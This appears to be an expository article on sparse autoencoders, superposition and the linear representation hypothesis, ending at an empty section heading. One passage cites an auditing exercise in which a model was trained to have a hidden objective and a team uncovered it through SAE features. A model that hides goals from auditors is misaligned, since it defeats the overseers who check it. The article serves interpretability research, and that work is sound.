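# Do sparse autoencoder features reflect a language model's own geometry? The linear representation hypothesis and the evidence

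## Sparse autoencoders and the geometry of activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations, or internal numbers, of a larger one, usually a language model, to break them into parts that a person can interpret. Each part, called a feature, has a direction in the space of activations. Within a single SAE, some directions point nearly the same way, many fall into clusters, and a few groups together reconstruct shapes such as a ring. Researchers disagree about whether this arrangement comes from the language model or from the SAE.

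### Activations and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, the list has 768 numbers, so an activation can be described geometrically as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

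*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector that is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. No axis of this space is special, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have to find whichever directions are meaningful instead of interpreting individual coordinates.

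There may also be far more of those directions than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed how this can happen in small networks. The input x is a list of made-up features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i.

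Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, how many it stores depends on how often the features are zero. When they are never zero, the network stores the two most important at a right angle and drops the other three. When they are zero 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five, as a pentagon.

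The mathematics is a trade between two terms. For a purely linear network the loss is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the price of directions that are not at right angles, and in a linear network it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. ReLU changes the balance, because it wipes out negative interference, and a slightly negative bias b wipes out small positive interference too. The rarer the features, the less often two of them are active together and collide. Large spaces make this cheaper still: n dimensions hold only n directions at exact right angles, but a number of nearly perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n.

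Another result directly relevant to SAEs is that the angles between features in the toy networks depend on the statistics of the data. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always appear together, the network placed them at right angles if it had room and side by side if it did not. Features that never appeared together tended to end up opposite each other. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Work on toy models continues with *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) on interference among a network's weights. The broader idea that models represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, which has several versions of different strength.

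### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this with two linear maps and a filter. For an activation x,

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces the code z, one number for each SAE feature, and the function f sets most of these numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number in z, to give the reconstruction x̂. Each column of W_dec is one decoder direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises

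L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

that is, the squared error plus a penalty S on codes that are not sparse, with λ setting the exchange rate between the two. The language model stays frozen throughout. Dictionaries are large: the GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for 768 dimensions, or some 43 for every dimension.

In a three-dimensional example, an SAE has four features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same four vectors, with biases −3.5, −4.5, −0.2 and 0, and the decoder bias is zero. The activation is x = (3, 4, 1).

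The encoder takes the dot product of x with each vector and gets 3, 4, 1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Adding the biases gives −0.5, −0.5, 0.8 and 5. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so z = (0, 0, 0.8, 5). The decoder then computes 0.8 × d₃ + 5 × d₄ = (3, 4, 0.8). The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the entries of z, and λ is 0.1, it adds 0.58 and the loss is 0.62.

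Suppose the model has a feature for "blue" along d₁ and another for "square" along d₂, but none for "blue square". The code that matches the model's features is z = (3, 4, 1, 0). It rebuilds x perfectly, but its loss is 0.1 × 8 = 0.80, so training favours the code with the composite feature d₄, which has a lower loss on this input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the colour-and-shape example. Three colours and three shapes can be represented by six features with two active at a time, or by nine composites with one active at a time, and the sparsity penalty favours the nine if the SAE is large enough. Here d₄ lies 53 degrees from "blue" and 37 degrees from "square", so anyone who looked for clusters in this dictionary would find one that the sparsity penalty created by adding d₄ to the model's own two features.

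SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep z sparse:

- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and add an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, as in the example.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values for each token and need no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that one token can use more features than another, and switch to a fixed threshold after training.
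- JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each feature, zero whatever falls below it, and penalise the number of active features.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, borrow one of these filters (BatchTopK for their larger experiments) and nest the dictionary: the first block of features must rebuild the activation alone, then the first two blocks together, and so on.

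Researchers moved away from L1 because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, and so shrinks every activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also explain that halving the encoder's weights and biases while doubling the decoder's weights halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual way to prevent this rescaling is to hold every decoder direction to length 1, so that directions differ only in angle.

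### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of active features per token. It is 2 in the worked example. Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and L0 stayed between about 35 and 44. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

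1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

An explained variance of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than the average. A high value does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true directions. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything by spreading directions densely over the whole space, but its dictionary would have no structure worth studying. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the problem also occurs in finite SAEs. In a preprint, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once and some far more common than others. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions,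 and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, to decide whether an SAE had recovered a direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Researchers also use it to compare features within one dictionary or across two, though they disagree about how much they can infer from it about the concepts behind the vectors. They normally apply it to decoder weights. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) justifies this choice by arguing that encoder weights act as gates that must stay closed on most inputs, whereas decoder weights determine what a feature contributes to the residual stream. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, features with similar decoder directions tended to be active on the same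 tokens, at least when their cosine similarity was above 0.5.

### What counts as geometry

The coarsest property of a model's own geometry is how far its activations spread in each direction, which may be a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A finer property is the difference between class means, which is the vector obtained by subtracting the average activation for one kind of word from the average for another. If the model represents a relation uniformly, these vectors should be parallel, with the step from "man" to "woman" matching the step from "king" to "queen". Activations can also lie along curves, as when the days of the week form a circle.

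Researchers can study an SAE through the angles between its decoder directions, the clusters those directions form, and which features are active together. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, examined all three in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model. Their first search for parallelograms among decoder directions found mostly noise. They then searched the model's activations, where the parallelograms became much clearer after they removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as one for word length.

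Clusters gave a stronger result. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and clustered about 16,000 SAE features by whether they were active in the same stretches of text, without using the features' directions. The clusters occupied different regions of space, with the features for mathematics and code together in one of them. This match between clusters and regions disappeared when the researchers shuffled the cluster labels or replaced the learned directions with random ones. These tests rule out coincidence but don't show where the match came from.

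### Three sources of a pattern

The trained model is one possible source of the geometry in SAE features. Its weights may place activations for related concepts near each other, and the features of an SAE that reconstructs those activations well would then reflect that layout.

An SAE's features also depend on the text its makers choose for training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in that text, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. The kind of input can also change the directions an SAE learns. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studies a model that handles both text and images, and compares SAEs trained on its activations for different kinds of input. The SAEs trained on text stayed close to the original language model's dictionary at every layer, while those trained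 on images drifted away from it in the early layers.

Text can produce features that seem interpretable even when the model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that automated interpretability ratings were often close to those for trained transformers. But features in the random transformers tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained transformers responded to a wider range.

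The third source is the autoencoder itself, through its loss, design, size and random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed. In one SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Bussmann and colleagues showed that design also matters, using synthetic data whose true directions they knew. The data had a hierarchy, in which a specific feature such as "comma" never appears without its parent "punctuation mark". A standard SAE learned parent and child directions that overlapped heavily. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size, trained on the same data, recovered the true directions with little overlap, so the extra overlap came from the standard SAE's training objective.

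These sources are hard to separate because text affects the SAE in two ways. Text shapes the language model's weights during training, and any structure it leaves there belongs to the model. Text is also the sample run through the model to produce the activations for the SAE. If a cluster in the SAE's dictionary matches a pattern in the text, the model may have learned that pattern, or its activations may only reflect the pattern in the sample.

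The answer matters to anyone who uses SAE features to find out what a model is doing. Li and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. One team found it quickly by looking at SAE features that were active on worrying prompts and then at the training examples that had activated the same features. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* subtracts the contributions of chosen features from the residual stream and observes how the model's behaviour changes. If the chosen feature were d₄ from the worked example, the subtraction would remove both "blue" and "square", and the experimenter would attribute the effect to a concept that the model never had.

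Gaps in a feature's coverage are as troublesome as composite features. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily" because a separate feature represented that name. An auditor who relied on the larger SAE's general feature would conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

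## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) claims that a language model stores features as directions. SAEs represent features this way, so an SAE's features can match the model's own only if the model does too. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, some of them about human or animal cognition, and 612 by December 2025. Many of the recent papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, often an SAE. But the phrase covers at least four claims, and a network can satisfy one while violating another.

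### Four claims under one name

The oldest is the offset claim, that paired words such as these differ by the same step:

emb(king) − emb(queen) ≈ emb(man) − emb(woman)

where emb(x) is the vector that the model assigns to x. Theorists usually relax this, so that the steps must share a direction but may differ in length.

The probe claim is that a linear probe can read a feature from the model's activations. A linear probe is a classifier that computes Wx + b from an activation x to get a score for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. The feature counts as linear if the probe makes few errors for some choice of W and b.

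The steering claim is that adding a multiple of a fixed vector, x′ = x + αv, should change the model's output as if the feature itself had changed.

The sparse-sum claim is about whole activations:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Here the d's are fixed directions, m can be much larger than the number of dimensions, and only a few of the a's are nonzero for any one token. An SAE's decoder has this form, so this is the claim SAE research depends on. Lee and colleagues credit Park, Choe and Veitch with separating the offset, probe and steering claims and finding an inner product (a way of measuring angles) under which the three coincide.

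Without such special conditions, one can easily hold without the others. The preprint *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies a setting with two concepts, shape and colour, where this is easy to see. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the activation be (s, c, s × c). A linear probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies shape perfectly. But the step from circle to square is (2, 0, 2) for red objects and (2, 0, −2) for blue ones, and these vectors are at right angles. Steering also fails, because adding the step for red objects to a blue circle, (−1, −1, 1), gives (1, −1, 3), which does not match any of the four objects. A probe trained only on red objects would learn the direction (1, 0, 1), on which blue squares and blue circles both score zero.

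Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that the information is represented linearly, but only an intervention can test whether later layers use it.

### The strong and weak forms

The four claims do not specify how many features they apply to. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which networks represent "some or many" of their features as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority of them that way.

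Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form was probably false. One of Smith's arguments uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In chess, AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it led to better results in a very deep search of possible continuations, and there may be no variable in the system that holds the reason for the choice. The example shows that a system can act on knowledge without storing it explicitly, but it doesn't show that language models do this, and Smith concedes that a literal tree search inside a language model's weights would be surprising.

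Smith also points out that SAE research tends to rely on a separate assumption, monosemanticity, that a person can understand what each direction represents in isolation. This assumption could be false even if the strong form were true. For example, a network might use a direction to count how often it has repeated some internal step, and nobody could work out what the direction means from the inputs that activate it. Both assumptions must hold if we are to certify a model as safe by listing all its features and checking each one. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

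A single good counterexample can refute the strong form, at least for the network in question. The weak form is much harder to refute because it claims only that some features have directions, so a defender can reply that any feature found without one was not among them. Finding a direction for one feature also tells us little about whether the next has one. Lee and colleagues note that even features with the same name can differ. One study of gender looked at pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. New models also keep arriving, each with its own activation space. Smith later explained that "well supported" had meant only that one can often find uncontroversial examples of networks that represent something with a direction, which is true but far too weak a premise for a method.

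Lee and colleagues propose to make the hypothesis testable by stating it for one case at a time. One fixes a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs, and calls the feature linearly represented if there are a W and a b such that

E[ loss(W · emb(x) + b, true value of the feature) ] ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε chosen in advance. Whether the model uses the feature is then a second question, which needs a specified intervention and a predicted change in output. On this definition "is the LRH true?" has no general answer.

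### How much depends on the feature and the test

GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, can complete analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The method computes emb(b) − emb(a) + emb(c) and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe reached 75% on one set of analogies but scored below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark. The first result alone would suggest that constant offsets are a general property of word vectors, which the second result contradicts.

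Othello-GPT, a small transformer with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations, is a sharper case. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from the activations while linear probes did poorly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes these non-linear probes as 64 separate two-layer networks, one for each square. The model seemed to represent the board, but not linearly.

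In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but tested whether the disc on a square belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

| Probe | Possible answers for each square | Accuracy, from lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
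| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the most common answer for each square at each point in the game is 61.8% accurate, so the linear probe for black and white did barely better than that in the earliest activations. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

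The players alternate, so "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. If m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and p is +1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones, then the colour is m × p. No weighted sum of m and p gives their product, but a non-linear probe can compute it, so the two sets of experimental results are consistent.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a vector to the activations to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, then counted errors in the predicted legal moves, judged against the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The earlier and more complicated method, which adjusts activations step by step using a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

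An apparently non-linear feature is not necessarily a linear one that researchers have misdescribed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with redescribing features this way. Suppose a model of the physical world contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since Newton's law of gravity uses the square, the second may be the more natural description for the model. If researchers can always choose the feature after looking at the activations, the hypothesis again risks becoming empty.

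### A network that uses size instead of direction

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a stronger counterexample, one where redescription doesn't help, in gated recurrent units (GRUs). GRUs are an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector. The researchers trained GRUs of several sizes to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them.

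The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, or set of directions. To test this, they looked for a subspace they could swap between two sequences to change only the token at a chosen position. The swap worked every time in the GRU with 1,024 dimensions but never in the GRU with 64 dimensions, even though the smaller GRU repeated 97% of the sequences correctly. A variant that looked for subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens worked 1% of the time in the smaller GRU.

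The small networks had learned to mark position by magnitude. Each token has one direction wherever it occurs, and the network adds it to the memory at a scale that shrinks with position. In a simplified version with scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence "a b a" becomes

1 × a + 0.1 × b + 0.01 × a = 1.01a + 0.1b

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the dominant token, a, and subtracts its contribution. This leaves 0.1b + 0.01a, so the network outputs b next, and then a. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels it layer by layer. They edited the memory by replacing one token's vector with another's at the scale for that position, and the edit succeeded 87% of the time in the 64-dimensional GRU.

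No linear probe can read the third token from such a memory, because its contribution is in the hundredths and any weighted sum sensitive enough to detect it would respond a hundred times more strongly to the first token. But the onion needs only 30 directions, while a separate direction for each combination of token and position would require close to 300.

This refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. Only the two smallest GRUs, with 48 and 64 dimensions, learned the onion as their sole solution. The onion also suits tasks in which the network retrieves items in a fixed order, and would be a poor general memory. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since they too have to fit many features into a limited space, but did not test this.

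### Why training might produce linear structure

Linear structure is still common enough to need an explanation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derived constant offsets from next-token prediction. In the paper's model, text reflects a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts. The context determines only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The next token determines all of them, so "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.

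The language model turns the context x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y, and computes

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in a comparison of two:

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

If gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the right odds, then in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male against female are the same for all pairs of words that differ only in gender. So g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with the vector for each such context. The two offsets can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these context vectors.

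Contexts that do settle gender need a different argument, because the correct odds there are infinite. Jiang and colleagues analyse a simplified version of training in which the context vectors stay fixed and only the token vectors change. The token vectors are trained by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step. The offsets have to keep growing to drive the probability of the wrong word towards zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that the growing offsets all turn towards a single direction, so the cosine similarity between any two of them approaches 1.

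The proof covers only the last layer. The vector f(x) is defined as the one the model multiplies by the token vectors, and the formula for p(y | x) does not constrain earlier activations. An activation in the middle of the network still passes through several non-linear layers, which could in principle decode almost any format. Researchers train SAEs mostly on middle layers, so they cannot cite the theorem as a justification.

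Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering usually work best in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model, for instance, the fifteenth layer was best for a range of behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. But several of the known non-linear representations come from the last layer, where the theory predicts linearity. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

More recent theory relaxes some of the assumptions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that a token reveals every concept behind it. They show that, under certain conditions,

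f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log-probability of each combination of concepts c given the context, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Offsets, probes and steering vectors can all be derived from A, which explains why they so often agree. The approximation is close only if the context and the next token together nearly determine the concepts, and it again concerns the last layer. Liu and colleagues use the result to propose a test for SAEs, in which a linear probe trained on labelled examples of a concept sets an upper bound on how well SAE features can recover it.

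Yang and colleagues ask how parallel the offsets become during training, and their answer is often "not perfectly". They measure this by the cosine similarity α between the shape offset for red objects and the shape offset for blue ones. For a simplified linear network, they derive the value that α approaches at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the targets that the network learns to produce. The offsets end up exactly parallel if either is zero, but α is only 0.6 if both are 0.25. The derivation assumes two concepts, symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal, but α also levelled off well below 1 in an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of simple shapes.

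They also find that α depends less on the targets and more on the inputs in networks with ReLU units. Some of what looks like a network's own linear geometry may therefore come from the layout of its inputs. The statistics of the training text also seem to matter. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and others on two open language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Linear relations tended to appear when the two terms often occurred together in the training data, although it is not clear that frequency is the cause.

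### What an SAE needs besides linearity

Suppose that every feature at some layer does have its own direction. Reading those features with an SAE still requires four more premises:

- Only a few features are active on any one token. Otherwise a sparse code cannot match the true combination.
- The directions are far enough apart. If they crowd together, different combinations of features can produce the same activation.
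- The SAE has enough features to give each model feature its own, and its training does not reward it for spending any surplus on composites such as "blue square".
- The encoder can pick out the right features from the activation, even though it gets only one dot product per feature and a simple filter.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear map can also read each feature's value back out. For m features with at most k active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for both. The paper also proves that a linear decoder needs nearly that many, which is more than representation alone requires. Squaring m only doubles this bound, while doubling k quadruples it.

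An SAE can fail even when the LRH holds. Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). When d₁ and d₂ are both active at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). But another pair of features gives the same activation, since 0.25d₁ + 1.25d₃ is also (1, 1). The activation alone can't show which pair the model used, and an L1 penalty pushes the SAE toward the wrong one because its strengths add up to 1.5 instead of 2.

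Suppose that only one of the three features is ever active, at a strength between 0 and 1. Every activation then lies on one of three separate lines, so the ambiguity disappears. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder will still make mistakes. Its unit for d₃ switches on when w · x exceeds a threshold, for some vector w = (w₁, w₂). If we scale w so that w · d₃ = 1, then 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1, and at least one of w₁ and w₂ must be 0.71 or more. So d₁ or d₂ at full strength scores at least as high as d₃ does at strength 0.71. A threshold high enough to keep d₁ and d₂ from switching the unit on misses d₃ whenever it is weaker than that. A TopK encoder with k = 1 avoids this problem because it compares the scores with one another, but it cannot resolve the ambiguity at (1, 1).

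The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues is a larger example of the same kind. They built the data so that the sparse-sum claim was true, and every SAE still missed most of the directions.

The reverse can happen too. In the simplified onion, every memory is a weighted sum of 30 token directions, with at most nine active. An SAE whose dictionary contained those 30 directions could reconstruct every memory exactly, with an explained variance of 1. (Csordás and colleagues did not train one, and a real SAE would probably do worse because the scale in their GRUs can differ from one coordinate to another.) For "a b a", its code would be 1.01 for a and 0.1 for b. A researcher could tell from the active features that the sequence contains a and b, but no feature would represent "a in third place", which the network needs in order to finish the sequence.

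## The view that features inherit the model's geometry

An SAE is trained only on a language model's activations, and its loss rewards a dictionary that reconstructs them accurately. If the model places related concepts close together, it seems natural that the SAE's directions for those concepts would be close together too. Clusters and other patterns in the dictionary would then be properties of the model. The strongest form of this view is that each decoder direction matches one of the model's own feature directions, and that the angle between two decoder directions equals the angle between the corresponding model features.

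### What good reconstruction guarantees

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the basic argument that because the SAE learns to reconstruct its input accurately, the features in its code must also be present in the activations.

Part of this view is easy to prove. If activations vary along a direction u and every decoder direction is perpendicular to u, the reconstruction has the same value along u for every token, so it misses all the variation there. If u carries 5% of the total variance, the explained variance cannot exceed 0.95. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.99 therefore cannot leave out any direction that carries more than 1% of the variance.

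This constrains the span of the dictionary, meaning the set of points that its directions can reach, but the constraint is weak. With 32 directions for every dimension, even a random dictionary would reach the whole space. (Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions as a baseline for this reason.)

Sparsity constrains the dictionary further. If an SAE can use only k features per token, it can reconstruct an activation well only when that activation lies near a flat piece of space, such as a line or a plane, spanned by k of its directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the result as flat patches covering a curved surface. The patches have to lie where the activations are. Mistakes also add most to the squared error where the activations vary most, so a good dictionary should have more of its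 directions there.

Reconstruction does much less to determine which directions span each patch. Suppose the activations fill a disc evenly and the SAE can use two features per token. Four directions (right, left, up and down) reconstruct every point exactly. The same four directions rotated by 30 degrees do too, and the average L1 penalty is unchanged because the disc is round. Both dictionaries therefore have the same average loss. Both also contain right angles that correspond to nothing in the activations, which have no preferred directions.

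The freedom disappears if the activations are sparse enough. Suppose instead that they lie on two lines that cross at 53 degrees, and that the SAE can use only one feature per token. It can then reconstruct the activations without error only if its features point along those two lines, so the dictionary inherits the 53-degree angle. The argument that single features inherit the model's geometry therefore depends on how closely real activations resemble the two lines rather than the disc.

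### When a sparse code is unique

Signal processing has a theorem about this. Fix a dictionary, and suppose that an activation x is a sum of k of its directions. Could a different code with k or fewer active entries give the same x? The answer depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) states the standard result, which is that the code is unique if

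k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, credits the theorem to papers by Donoho and others from 2001 and 2003.

The proof is short. If two codes give the same x, then subtracting one from the other gives a set of at most 2k directions whose weighted sum is zero. So we need to know how few directions can cancel in this way. Suppose that s of them do, with weights c₁ to c_s, and let c₁ be the largest in size. Taking the dot product of the whole sum with d₁ gives

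c₁ + c₂(d₂ · d₁) + … + c_s(d_s · d₁) = 0

Each of the s − 1 terms after the first is at most μ|c₁| in size, and together they must cancel c₁. So (s − 1)μ must be at least 1, and s must be at least 1 + 1/μ. If 2k is smaller than 1 + 1/μ, no cancellation is possible and the two codes must be the same.

In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), so μ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125. The theorem therefore guarantees a unique code only when one feature is active, which is consistent with the ambiguity at (1, 1), where two features were active.

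The guarantee does not stretch to SAEs of realistic size. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. However cleverly one arranges N directions in m dimensions, their coherence cannot fall below a floor known as the Welch bound. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) gives the formula:

μ ≥ √[(N − m) / (m(N − 1))]

With N = 73,728 and m = 2,304, this is √[71,424 / (2,304 × 73,727)], or about 0.0205. Then 1/μ is about 48.8 and the bound on k is about 24.9, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active features. Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320.

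Better training cannot close this gap. To guarantee uniqueness for 80 active features, μ would have to be below 1/159, which means every pair of directions would have to be within 0.4 degrees of a right angle. Fitting 73,728 directions that close to perpendicular would take about 18,800 dimensions. Even the guarantee for 24 active features requires a perfectly arranged dictionary. A single pair of directions with a cosine similarity of one third or more reduces it to one active feature.

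None of this proves that SAE codes are ambiguous. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very cautious, because it has to cover every possible combination of k features, including combinations that no text ever produces. Nelson and colleagues work with a looser condition that concerns only the combinations an SAE actually uses. They take the features active in either of two observed codes and require that, for any weights z on those features,

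(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. In words, the sum of the weighted directions must have nearly the same length as the list of weights, which fails if some of the directions nearly cancel. They report that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy this approximately, and prove that the codes are then nearly unique, provided that features occur in varied enough combinations. The same paper also contains a warning. It proves that for some dictionaries, any encoder has a rival that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. So two SAEs could share a dictionary and an error rate and still disagree about which concepts are present.

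The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn its directions and codes together. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, says this harder problem requires diverse codes and a dictionary in which every set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly independent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that a TopK SAE's features are unique, apart from their order and scale, if the SAE achieves exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version that doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance, but the features must be nearly at right angles to each other and each activation can contain only a limited number of them.

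*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the most pessimistic case. In its theory, an SAE fully recovers the true features when they are so rare that nearly every activation contains at most one, as in the two-lines example. An SAE run at an L0 of 80 is far from that condition and also has some reconstruction error, so none of these theorems can guarantee that its directions come from the model, and the question has to be tested empirically.

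### Removing a subspace and retraining

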